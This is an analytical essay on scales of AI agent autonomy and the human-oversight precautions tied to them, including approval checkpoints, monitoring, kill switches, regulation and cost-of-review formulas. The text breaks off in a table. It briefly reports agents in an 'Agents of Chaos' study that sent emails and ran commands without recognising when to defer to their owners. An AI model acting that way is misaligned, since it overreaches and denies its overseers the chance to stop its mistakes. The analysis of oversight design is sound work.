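The claim that autonomy is a design decision is convincing when a developer wants to reduce autonomy, because software that blocks every action until a person approves it will limit any agent, however capable. Raising autonomy is harder because the upper levels require particular skills. A Level 3 agent has to know what the user could usefully tell it and when to ask. A Level 4 agent has to recognise consequential actions that the user didn't list beforehand, which Feng and colleagues concede may be challenging. A developer can run an agent that lacks this skill at Level 4, but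 it will then take some consequential actions without asking.

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) seem to have had this problem. They sent emails, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but they couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. The study therefore rates them at Level 2 on the six-level scale that Mirsky proposed in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025). Level 2 agents can carry out well-defined parts of a task, while Level 3 agents can also tell when a situation exceeds their competence and hand control to a human.

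An agent that knows its limits and asks for help at the right moment ranks higher on Mirsky's scale, because it has a skill that other agents lack, but lower on Feng and colleagues' scale, because its user is more involved. An overconfident agent that never asks could be at Level 2 on Mirsky's scale and Level 5 on Feng and colleagues'. It is probably more dangerous than the agent that asks, but a safeguard that started at Mirsky's Level 3 would not apply to it.

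### Permission on one scale, capability on another

Zheng and colleagues avoid some of this trouble by using two scales. Their permitted levels, A1 to A5, describe how much autonomy an organisation allows an agent in a given deployment, while their capability levels, C1 to C5, describe what the system could do without restrictions.

| Step | Permitted level (A) | Capability level (C) |
|---|---|---|
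| 1 | Carry out a small, bounded task when a person calls on the agent | Recognise patterns or reason simply, and return a result |
| 2 | Give advice, while people carry out every action | Reason well enough to help people decide |
| 3 | Carry out multi-step work under supervision, where each action has approval, a way to reverse it or some protection against damage | Plan and use tools to finish a task that a person has defined |
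| 4 | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of individual actions | Plan and finish an open-ended job when given only a goal |
| 5 | Make and carry out decisions across an organisation, within policies that people have set | Run a whole operation, monitoring it and adapting |

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the difference between C3 and C4 with two requests. A C3 system can respond to "analyze this dataset", while a C4 system can respond to "build a market analysis report", which requires it to find the data itself. For the coding agent, the corresponding requests might be to correct the rounding in a named function and to deal with a customer's complaint. Zheng and colleagues put some AI coding tools at C3 and the most advanced at C4.

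Autonomy rises unevenly across the permitted levels. An A1 agent may carry out a task when someone calls on it, while an A2 agent may only advise. The agent therefore loses some freedom at A2, although its influence grows from one local task to the decisions people make on its advice. From A3 upwards, human control loosens more clearly. People supervise the work at A3, set goals and limits beforehand at A4, and set only policies at A5. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at A3 or below.

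Their decision flowchart connects the two scales. A system's capability level caps its permission level, so a C3 system can get A3 at most. If reviewers find the risk at that level unacceptable, they consider a lower one. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the application goes back for redesign. The flowchart doesn't define acceptable risk, so two companies could follow it correctly and permit different levels for the same agent. ExxonMobil uses its existing risk questionnaires, and Zheng and colleagues tell other organisations to use their own.

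The main example is a data-engineering system that finds and repairs gaps in ExxonMobil's data, including live readings from drilling sensors. A supervising agent passes requests to four specialised agents. When a user tells the system to "find and fix data gaps", the supervising agent has one agent locate the gaps and another search the logs for the cause, then has a repair job started to fill them. Each specialised agent reaches only C3. The reviewers rated the whole system C4 because it breaks a goal into parts and coordinates the work. They didn't rate it C5 because it doesn't continuously monitor itself and adapt.

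The reviewers held the system at A3, one level below its ceiling. An unsupervised repair job could corrupt data that other systems depend on, introduce unnoticed errors or waste a lot of computing power. A person therefore approves consequential actions and can step in. The reviewers thought A3 was low enough because people can check the results against independent data, the specialised agents take only three or four steps at a time, and the repairs are reversible. They would also have accepted A2, where the system only recommends repairs, and the company can move between the two levels without reassessing its capability.

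The argument from reversibility is weaker than it looks. Even if the company can undo a repair in the database, that won't correct what another system has already done with the bad data. The company also can't reverse an error that nobody notices. Much of the protection therefore comes from human approval before the job runs.

A second ExxonMobil system answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells, drawing on about 20,000 field reports a year. The reviewers rated it C3 and limited it to A2, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. They also saw signs of C4, but kept it at C3 mainly because it sends each question to one specialised agent, whereas the data-engineering system combines several to reach a goal. That is a small difference on which to decide whether a system may ever pursue a goal without anyone supervising the individual steps,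 which only A4 and A5 allow. Both assessments come from the company that built the framework, and Zheng and colleagues leave how much reviewers differ to future work.

### Six levels of approval

Jim Reavis runs the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, sketches six levels that deliberately echo SAE J3016, and presents them as an invitation to discussion. They differ mainly in what a person has to approve:

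- Level 0: the AI provides information and people take every action.
- Level 1: the AI acts, but a person approves each action first.
- Level 2: a person approves a plan, such as reorganising a body of code, and the AI makes the dozens of changes without asking again.
- Level 3: the AI decides for itself within set boundaries and asks when it reaches one. It might approve expenses up to $1,000, or change development systems but not the ones customers use.
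- Level 4: the AI works across a broad scope while people watch for anomalies.
- Level 5: the AI sets goals and may modify its own behaviour.

Reavis considers Level 5 unsuitable for businesses today and includes it only to complete the scale.

Level 3 on Reavis's scale is similar to SAE Level 3. An agent that asks for guidance at a $1,000 limit is like a car that asks its user to take over at the edge of its operational design domain. But the two scales differ at Level 4. An SAE Level 4 car brings itself to a safe stop if nobody responds, so its passenger can sleep. At Reavis's Level 4, people have to notice problems and intervene, perhaps around the clock. A car that needed that supervision would be at SAE Level 2. A manager who knows the driving levels could easily take "Level 4" to mean that nobody needs to watch the agent.

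### Scales built on the AI's role or its share of the work

Google DeepMind made an earlier attempt to borrow from the driving levels. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) wanted a common way to describe progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Their main scale compares a system's performance with that of skilled adults. A "Competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile and an "Expert" system at least the 90th. The ratings depend on what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

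They added a separate scale for autonomy, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce. Its levels describe the AI's role:

1. As a tool, the AI automates minor parts of a task that a human fully controls.
2. As a consultant, it has a substantive part, but only when a human invokes it.
3. As a collaborator, it is the human's equal in setting goals and doing the work.
4. As an expert, it leads, and the human gives guidance or does some of the subtasks.
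5. As an agent, it is fully autonomous.

Scales can use the same word for different levels. Morris and colleagues place "consultant" below "collaborator", while Feng and colleagues place it above, because the terms describe the AI's role in the earlier scale and the user's role in the later one. Morris and colleagues also call their top level "agent", which is awkward now because most systems that people call agents are not fully autonomous.

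Morris and colleagues expected higher levels of autonomy to become available as capabilities grew. This is a reasonable forecast, but it gives little information about what any particular company allows. Ratings based on ability also go out of date. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models only "Emerging" overall, the lowest AI level on their performance scale. Zheng and colleagues warn that autonomy levels tied to particular models or benchmarks become obsolete, and they define their own capability levels by observable behaviour.

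A scale can also measure how much of the work the system does. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats autonomy as one of four dimensions of an agent, alongside efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Its autonomy levels, adapted from SAE's, start with a system that automates a single task. Systems at higher levels perform a range of tasks, then the majority of tasks, then all tasks in certain circumstances, and finally all tasks without oversight. These levels also lack a fixed task to measure against. For example, whether the coding agent does "the majority" of the work on the tax complaint depends on whether that work includes refunding the customers who overpaid.

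### The coding agent on seven scales

A third arrangement for the coding agent makes the differences easier to see. The engineer forwards the complaint, and the agent finds the fault, then writes and tests the fix, all on its own. It asks the engineer only once, before deploying. The table applies each scale's definitions to this arrangement and the two earlier ones.

| Scale | What varies | Engineer approves every step | Engineer approves only deployment | Engineer approves nothing |
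|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, 1–5 | User's role | 1 or 4 | 4 | 4 or 5 |
| Zheng and colleagues, A1–A5 | Supervision and scope of the work | A3 | A3 | A4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, C1–C5 | System's ability | C4 | C4 | C4 |
| Reavis, 0–5 | What a person approves | 1 | 3 | 3 or 4 |
| Morris and colleagues, 1–5 | AI's role | 2 or 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 1–5 | Share of the tasks | 2 | 3 | 4 or 5 |
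| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, A0–A4 | Who executes consequential actions | A2 | A2 | A3 |

The scales disagree most about the move from approving every step to approving only deployment. This move raises the agent two levels on Reavis's scale but doesn't change its level on either of the scales that use A-numbers. Zheng and colleagues count edits to a code repository as reversible, so those edits don't need approval at A3 anyway. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* considers only consequential actions, and if deployment is the only one, the engineer still approves all of them. A company that stopped reviewing its agent's edits would therefore have to add safeguards under Reavis's scale but not under the other two.

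Some of the double entries depend on facts that a successful run wouldn't reveal. On Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent that works without the engineer's approval is at Level 4 if it would ask for help when stuck, and at Level 5 if it has no way to ask. The two agents do the same things when the fix goes smoothly. On Reavis's scale, the agent is at Level 3 if the company enforces boundaries around it, such as access to one repository, and at Level 4 if the company mostly relies on someone noticing trouble.

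The double entry for Morris and colleagues and the first one for Feng and colleagues both occur because the agent leads the work but can't take a step until the engineer agrees.

Few of these scales have a clear place for an agent that announces a deployment and goes ahead after ten minutes unless the engineer objects. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, the engineer is not an approver, because the agent can proceed without a reply. The observer role doesn't fit either, because an observer can only switch everything off, while the engineer can cancel a single deployment. The OECD's four-level classification, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, does have a level for this kind of agent. A "human-on-the-loop" system acts unless someone steps in to stop it, and it ranks just above a system that waits for approval.

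The table also assumes that an agent has one level. J3016 gives each feature of a car its own level, and some agent scales do something similar. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent has a separate level for each skill. It moves up a level in a skill only after there is evidence of its competence and a recorded human authorisation, and it moves down automatically if quality falls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has the organisation choose a level for each class of task. The coding agent could then run tests at a high level and deploy at a low one.

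Reavis sees the appeal of this but worries that it would make the scheme unwieldy. A single level is simpler to regulate but less informative. If it is based on the agent's most independent activity, running harmless tests independently could trigger heavy regulatory duties. An average across activities could hide that the agent deploys on its own.

### One approval after many searches

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rated agents by reading their code. They describe a case that their categories don't settle, in which one agent needs a person's approval only after it has tried several tools for finding information, and another needs approval after each mouse click. They suggest that which agent is more autonomous might depend on the kinds of action that need approval.

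The clicking agent asks far more often, so a simple count rates it as less autonomous, but it can still take the more consequential action before asking. Suppose the searching agent reads sixty files and then asks before it changes anything. Nothing it has done alone can affect a customer's invoice. But if the clicking agent works in the company's deployment tool, one button there releases the new version. If it asks after each click, as in the original case, the engineer learns about the release only after it has happened.

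*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* handles this better because it bases its levels on which rights a system exercises without a human at the moment of action. Level 3 starts when a system uses tools on its own, Level 4 when it takes actions on its own, and Level 5 when it delegates on its own. The searching agent is then at Level 3 at most, while the clicking agent is at Level 4 even though it asks a human after each click. If it asked before each click, it would rank below the searching agent.

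Requiring approval before every action means little unless "action" is defined. A developer can put two hundred edits and a deployment into one script and have the agent ask permission to run it. Because the agent asks before its only action, this seems to be Level 1 on Reavis's scale. But the engineer who approves the script is in effect approving a plan, which is Level 2, and may not have read it.

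The worst thing an agent can do between approvals is a better guide to precaution than the number of approvals. Zheng and colleagues come close to using this measure at A3, where an unapproved action is acceptable if someone can reverse it or limit the damage. Oddly, if the software company builds a reliable way to withdraw a bad release, unapproved deployments could then count as A3 instead of A4, even though the agent asks for approval no more often than before.

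Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action and grade it on a separate scale of agency. Their autonomy levels cover only how people and the agent share control, review and responsibility. Separating the scales makes each simpler to apply, but a precautionary trigger would then need both. On the autonomy scale alone, sixty unapproved searches and an unapproved release to every customer could have the same level.

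## Which precautions the levels trigger

Among the proposals that attach duties to their levels, the requirements range from a doctor's authorisation of a single order to a ban on the top level.

### Two boundaries in clinical care

According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, existing frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight of clinical AI should scale with autonomy. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels that could help define this. The table applies them to a hypothetical system for patients with low blood potassium.

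| Level | Name | What the system might do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Display the test result and the hospital's guideline |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend a dose, which the doctor then orders |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare the order, which the doctor releases |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Release the order itself for patients who meet set conditions |
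| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Adjust the treatment for weeks as new results arrive |

Liu and Liu call the step from A1 to A2 the action-enablement boundary. Above it, the system prepares actions that the hospital's software can execute, so a person must give explicit and informed authorisation for each case before the system releases anything. At A1 the doctor still has to write the order and may notice a wrong dose while doing so, but at A2 the doctor only has to click. The safeguard therefore applies from A2, even though the system cannot yet act alone at that level.

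The step from A2 to A3 is the delegation boundary. At A3 and above, the system acts without a clinician approving individual orders before they take effect, so the hospital has to decide in advance which patients and actions the system can handle. Liu and Liu propose an "automation scope of practice", a record of the system's permissions and operating conditions, much like the operational design domain of a car. They also propose an autonomy safety case, which links the system's authority to evidence from the particular deployment and states the remaining risks. Both documents matter most at A3 and above.

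A level on this scale applies to one task and action within a workflow, so the same system could be at A3 for repeating a blood test and at A1 for changing a drug. Liu and Liu also want hospitals to withhold, downgrade or suspend actions when the supporting conditions fail, for example if kidney test results stop reaching the system. Moving down one level at a time may be too slow. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* recommends suspending consequential autonomous actions at once in critical cases, while monitoring continues. If the designated reviewer doesn't confirm the handover, the alert goes to a backup and the system's permissions stay restricted.

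*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* has only one such turning point, at its Level 3, where a system moves from giving advice to carrying out delegated actions. Requirements would start to increase later under this framework than under Liu and Liu's, whose first boundary already covers a system that prepares an order.

Neither scheme's levels have yet been shown to make care safer. Liu and Liu classified documented systems and hypothetical scenarios, which illustrates their reasoning but doesn't establish that delegated action is safe. They call for independent studies of whether assessors agree on the levels and how the scheme affects care. They also treat greater autonomy as optional, so a hospital may reasonably stay at A1 or A2.

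The American Medical Association took a less formal approach in October 2026 with a nonbinding framework. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the association wants clinical authority to depend on evidence and continued performance. It says health care providers should define what an AI system may do and what oversight it needs, then revisit both as evidence accumulates.

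### Controls that grow with each level

In May 2026, Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, published four autonomy levels for businesses in general. IT-Online reproduces them with the controls Gartner recommends.

| Level | What the agent may do | Recommended controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Read defined data sources and show results to the person who asked | Limited data access, user authentication, usage logs and basic tests |
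| 2. Advise | Make drafts and recommendations, while people carry out every action | All Level 1 controls, tests of accuracy and training in when to rely on the output |
| 3. Act with approval | Write data, send messages or change settings after a person approves each action | Strong security testing, approval workflows with audit trails and incident response procedures |
| 4. Act autonomously | Act within guardrails, while people review exceptions, logs and overall results | Continuous monitoring, enforced guardrails, rapid rollback, automatic halts and clear ownership |

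Gartner argues for grading agents on the grounds that companies tend either to lock every agent down or to trust them all fully. Heavy controls on a simple agent slow the work and tempt staff to build their own tools unofficially, while light controls on an autonomous one let mistakes spread faster than people can catch them. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents because of governance gaps that they discover only after an incident.

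If the engineer approves only the deployment of the tax-rounding fix, the coding agent edits files without approval and so falls outside Level 3. The nearest level is 4, which has the heaviest controls, even though no change reaches a customer until the engineer agrees. The company could return the agent to Level 3 by having the engineer approve every edit, but that would take up the engineer's time and attention without addressing the main danger.

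*Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a guide for security teams, avoids this by setting a separate level for each of five classes of action: reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. The guide also gives every level an expiry date. Unless the accountable person renews it, any level above L2 then drops to L2, at which the agent acts only with approval. Most triggers rely on someone noticing that an agent has changed, but an expiry date lowers an agent's autonomy even if the organisation has forgotten about it.

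### Autonomy as one score among twelve

Liu and colleagues make autonomy only part of the calculation in their TrustX framework. An assessor chooses one of Feng and colleagues' five levels and then scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. One of these is autonomy again. Others include the number of systems within the agent's reach, the number of people a mistake could affect, the sensitivity of the data and whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. The framework then assigns a tier:

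- **Low:** every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5. The controls include documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight.
- **Medium:** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Autonomy levels 3 and 4 also move a borderline agent into this tier. The controls include a kill switch, limits on the model's behaviour and closer monitoring.
- **High:** any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at Level 5. The controls include third-party validation, continuous monitoring and reporting to regulators. The organisation's board may also have to approve the agent.

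Under these rules, the highest single score determines the tier in practice, and the average makes no difference. If every dimension scores 1, the average is also 1, and a single score of 2 puts the agent in the medium tier. There are therefore no borderline cases between low and medium for Levels 3 and 4 to affect. Level 5 also adds little, because an agent with no real-time oversight already scores 3 for autonomy.

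Liu and colleagues want one serious risk to decide a system's tier, however many harmless properties the system has, so the tier may not follow the autonomy level. In their examples, a decision-support tool at Level 1 or 2, which only advises people, averages 1.42 but gets the high tier because it may handle regulated data, while a purchasing and payments agent at Level 3 gets the medium tier. The payments agent's tier depends on a score of 1 for its authority to act, which the rubric reserves for read-only or advisory systems. Full authority to execute transactions scores a 3, which would put the agent in the high tier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret the scores differently, and this seems to have happened in their own examples.

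The coding agent would probably be in the high tier under all three arrangements, since a faulty release could affect every customer. Removing the engineer's approvals would therefore trigger no new precautions. Withdrawing the deployment password and confining the agent to a test system could lower its tier, because this would reduce the damage it could do.

A system made of several agents inherits the highest tier among them, regardless of how many times they hand tasks to one another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a reason to consider the number of handoffs as well. Suppose that each time one agent hands a task to another, there is an 8% chance that the second agent receives more authority than the first was entitled to pass on. Without controls, 8% of tasks end in an unauthorised action in a chain with one handoff, and 48.7% do in a chain with eight. If checks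 catch 95% of these expansions at each handoff and 90% of the remaining unauthorised actions at the end, the figure for eight handoffs falls to 0.32%. The percentages are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the handoffs fail independently.

*Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* combines only two factors, autonomy and impact on the trial. It includes impact because writing a summary for staff and explaining consent to participants can involve the same autonomy but very different consequences. Any high-impact use receives the strictest scrutiny, and so does any use that approaches autonomous action on patient safety or eligibility. Autonomy still changes the duties in this framework, which it rarely does in the TrustX framework.

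### A ban at the top level

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* attaches a stronger precaution to its top level than any of these schemes does. Mitchell and colleagues grade an agent by how much its model controls the program. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the output determines which path the program takes, which tools it uses and with what inputs, and whether it takes another step. At the top level, the model writes and runs new code.

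Their argument starts from the control people give up at each level. They examine the benefits and risks that autonomy brings for 14 values, from accuracy to truthfulness. They conclude that autonomy magnifies the risk for nine of them, including privacy, safety and security, and brings both risks and benefits for the other five, including efficiency. They consider the final step especially dangerous. Up to the fourth level, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block communication with third parties. An agent that writes and runs its own code may create security breaches the developers didn't foresee.

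Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit of full autonomy to weigh against these harms, and they prefer agents that leave people some control. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The paper draws on published research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, so it gives reasons to expect rising risk but does not measure it. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also opposes full autonomy.

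The scope of the ban depends on what counts as full autonomy. The paper's table puts any agent that creates and executes new code at the highest level. The coding agent would meet that definition if it wrote and ran a test, even if the engineer approved each step, so the ban would cover many ordinary programming tools. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that can run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent confined to a secure test environment would not be fully autonomous in that sense. This narrower ban is more plausible, but enforcing it would require testing whether the constraints hold.

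Supporters of fully autonomous agents argue that such agents might help researchers understand human intelligence or compensate for human error. Some writers also expect that artificial general intelligence would necessarily be fully autonomous, and its proponents hope it would help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over artificial general intelligence too, but this doesn't address whether such a system could be anything other than fully autonomous. If it couldn't, the ban also rules out artificial general intelligence, and the hoped-for benefits count against the ban. Mitchell and colleagues also find that agents become more useful as assistants at each higher level, which fits poorly with the conclusion that full autonomy has no clear benefit.

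Liu and colleagues object on practical grounds. They describe the paper as a position on what people should do rather than a repeatable method of classifying agents, and their own framework allows Level 5 agents with rigorous controls. The disagreement is partly about whether any safeguard could be good enough. Under a precautionary trigger, the developer knows what would allow the project to proceed. A ban offers no such route, so it needs either a reason to think that no safeguard will ever work or a condition for lifting it. Mitchell and colleagues call for better ways to verify that agents stay within their limits, but they don't make the ban depend on progress in verification.

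### Autonomy in law and official guidance

The EU AI Act refers to autonomy in several provisions but doesn't number its levels. Article 3(1), which has applied since February 2025, defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. This definition helps determine whether the Act covers a system, but it doesn't impose more duties on a system with more autonomy.

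Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, in proportion to their risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, such as screening job applicants, or on its role in certain regulated products, not on its autonomy. The coding agent would probably not be high-risk however independently it worked, while a system that ranks job applicants generally would be, even if a recruiter checked every ranking. The Act also doesn't define an agent, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out.

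The duties for high-risk systems also do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Annex XIII lists criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose AI model, the kind that developers can build many different agents on, poses a systemic risk. If it does, its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The model's level of autonomy is one criterion among many, alongside its size, the tools it can access and its number of users. These rules have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a figure developers can calculate, but it leaves the assessment of autonomy to judgement.

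European data protection law has something closer to an autonomy trigger. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. It distinguishes only between decisions with and without real human involvement, and it allows exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued a framework for agents in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the announcement from the digital ministry (MDDI), tells organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deployment, and to define "significant checkpoints" that require human approval. These checkpoints pause an agent's work and do not mark boundaries between autonomy levels. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) adds that each agent should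 have an identity tied to a supervising agent or user, and that organisations should use audits and real-time monitoring because people may trust automated systems too readily. IMDA added case studies and advice on third-party agents in May, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

Neither the Singapore framework nor the two European laws make a numbered level of agent autonomy a legal trigger for precautions. The Singapore framework is guidance, so a level in it would have no legal force. California's permits for vehicles at SAE Level 3 and above are a closer precedent.

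### Developers' capability thresholds

Leading AI developers have precautionary triggers of their own, but these mainly concern what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has High and Critical thresholds for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly uses "critical capability levels", and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers dangers such as a model's ability to help someone make biological weapons.

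These frameworks treat autonomy mostly as a capability, such as the ability to carry out AI research without help. A model that can plan a serious cyberattack may cross a threshold even if its user approves every command. A less capable model that a company lets deploy software unsupervised can stay well below these thresholds, even if it overcharges thousands of customers.

Capability triggers and autonomy triggers also apply at different times. A developer can test a model's capabilities before release, when nobody has yet decided how closely people will supervise the agents built on it. An autonomy trigger has to apply later, to whoever makes that decision, and again each time they change it. The two could work together, with the developer responsible for the model and the deployer for the agent.

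### Precaution or a balance of costs

A precautionary trigger requires its safeguard even when the safeguard costs more than the harm it is likely to prevent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes choosing the level of autonomy that makes the combined cost as low as possible. It defines autonomy, $a$, as the share of an agent's actions that no human reviews, from 0 to 1. The expected cost per action is

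$$T(a) = c_r(1-a) + ha(1+\beta a)$$

Here $c_r$ is the cost of reviewing one action, $h$ is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and $\beta$ measures how strongly errors spread when unreviewed actions build on each other. The first term is the cost of review, which falls as autonomy rises. The second is the expected harm, which rises faster and faster if $\beta$ is above zero.

If errors don't spread, the answer is all or nothing. The company should review every action when $h$ exceeds $c_r$, and none when it is lower. If errors do spread, the lowest cost is where one more unreviewed action would add as much harm as it saves in review:

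$$a^* = \frac{c_r-h}{2\beta h}$$

This formula applies when the result is between 0 and 1. Suppose it costs $10 to review one of the coding agent's actions, an unreviewed action causes $3 of harm on average, and $\beta$ is 1.5. The best share of actions to leave unreviewed is then 0.78, so the engineer should review about a fifth of them. This costs $7.28 per action, compared with $10 for reviewing everything and $7.50 for reviewing nothing. If the expected harm is $8, the best share drops to 0.08, and at $10 or more it is zero.

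The book reports the same three results, although it describes the harm in the first case as a third of the review cost. An exact third would give 0.67. It also concludes that full autonomy doesn't pay when errors spread, but this isn't always true under its equation. In this example, full autonomy is cheapest whenever the expected harm is $2.50 or less.

Both the calculation and a precautionary trigger would require human review of an action whose harm is large and well understood. They give different results for a highly autonomous agent that can do little damage, such as one that scans new legislation all day and posts summaries. The calculation would let it run alone, while a trigger at the top level could require an outside audit. The book also applies a result from research on security spending, which holds that, under broad assumptions, the best investment in protection never exceeds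 about 37% of the expected loss. A fixed duty on a fairly harmless agent could easily cost more than that.

In other cases precaution looks better. If more expensive engineering time raises the cost of a review from $10 to $12, the best share in the first example goes from 0.78 to 1, which means the company should stop reviewing altogether even though the agent is as dangerous as before. The calculation also accounts only for average harm. A guaranteed loss of $3 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $3 million give the same value of $h$, but the precautionary principle is meant for threats like the second.

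The result also depends on whose losses the company counts. If it counts only its own, it will choose more autonomy than its customers would want. The book recognises the problem of harm to outsiders, but the company still has to include that harm in its estimate.

The biggest difficulty may be estimating the harm at all. According to the book, nobody has measured these parameters for agents in real use. A new agent has no accident record, and the company that wants to deploy it is likely to supply the estimate. That company would be tempted to understate the harm, much as it would be tempted to declare a low autonomy level. A precautionary trigger doesn't require an estimate of harm for every agent, although someone still has to decide where to put the boundary.

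The book suggests combining the approaches. Certain actions must always have human review, whatever it costs, because the law requires it. The book's example is a decision with legal effect on a person under Article 22 of the GDPR, though it leaves out the article's exceptions. For other actions, the company chooses the cheapest mix of review and autonomy that its staff can manage. If the agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the engineers can review only 100, at least 90% will go unreviewed unless the company hires more reviewers or slows the agent down.

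For the coding agent, a rule could require approval before every deployment and let the company calculate how many edits to check. The book predicts that companies will lobby against legal limits in proportion to the savings they give up, so pressure to loosen such a rule would be greatest where human review is most expensive.

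## Whether a higher level means greater risk

Safeguards that increase with an agent's autonomy level are well placed only if higher levels are more dangerous. There are good reasons to expect this, but they apply better when one agent is given more freedom than when different agents are compared.

### Why risk might rise with autonomy

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for expecting more harm from more independent systems. The paper calls a system more "agentic" the more it can reach a goal without being told how, affect the world directly, pursue a measurable objective and plan over long periods. Companies and armed forces have strong incentives to deploy such systems, so the paper urges people to anticipate the harms instead of reacting to them.

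Chan and colleagues are partly concerned about accountability. They cite earlier work on a "responsibility gap" between engineers and the distant consequences of the systems they build. They insist that people remain responsible, but finding out what went wrong becomes harder because an explanation of one decision may not reveal the plan behind a long series of them. If the coding agent corrects the tax rounding on its own and overcharges customers, an investigator may have to read forty edits, none of which looks wrong by itself. If an engineer approved each edit, the investigator can at least ask the engineer why.

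Simple errors can also compound over many steps when no user intervenes, as Feng and colleagues warn. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps. The chance of at least one mistake is 63%. If an engineer checks every step and catches nine in ten mistakes, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 10%. These figures assume that the steps are independent and that the agent never catches its own mistakes. A coding agent that runs tests will catch some. But if an agent misreads a tax rule at the start, everything it builds on that reading may be wrong even if it makes no further mistakes.

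Gartner argued for heavier controls on autonomous agents because their mistakes can spread faster than people can catch them. If an engineer doesn't read the log until the next morning, the agent may have spent all night building on its first mistake. Feng and colleagues also describe a security risk, since more autonomy gives attackers more ways in. For example, a Level 4 agent may store its user's passwords.

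Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that an agent can become more autonomous only if people direct or oversee it less often or less strongly. For a given agent and task, that usually means fewer chances to stop a mistake. The exception is work that the agent understands better than people do, where human intervention may add errors.

All this is reasoning about what should happen, and little of it has been tested by measurement. Chan and colleagues themselves wanted metrics for agency so that researchers could study when it is associated with harm, and Anthropic has since scored agents' actions for both risk and autonomy.

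### Autonomous agents that can do little

Chan and colleagues also give a clear counterexample. Many factory robots are highly autonomous but work only inside the factory and affect only the product. In the paper's terms, they have autonomy without agency. A robot arm can still injure a worker who comes too close, so its safety depends on limiting what it can reach.

The paper suggests a threshold of agency above which society might forbid systems in sectors such as energy, finance and health care. Autonomy corresponds mainly to one of the four characteristics of agency, acting on the world without a person in between, so the paper supports a trigger based on autonomy less than it first appears to.

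The unsupervised calculator agent that Feng and colleagues describe is a similar case, but whether it is harmless depends on who uses its results. If the software company's billing system used this agent to calculate the tax on every invoice, one rounding error would reach every customer. An assessor would have to trace where the agent's output goes as well as list its tools.

A lower level doesn't always mean less danger either. Feng and colleagues judged an agent that earns money alone to be about as risky as one that needs a single click of approval. Some developers' safety frameworks would rate the first agent as more dangerous, because they test whether a system can complete such a task alone.

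This judgement is convincing when the user wants the agent to succeed and has no reason to refuse. It is weaker when the person is looking for mistakes, like an engineer who checks a tax fix before deployment. The value of requiring approval depends on how many bad actions the person stops.

### A comparison with invented figures

A simple formula combines these considerations:

$$\text{expected loss per action} = \text{chance of error} \times \text{loss} \times \text{chance that no human catches it}$$

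The table applies it to an agent that can only read documents and an agent that makes large payments. All the figures are invented.

| Agent | Chance of error | Loss from an error | Chance that no human catches it | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only, supervised | 0.01 | $10 | 0.1 | $0.01 |
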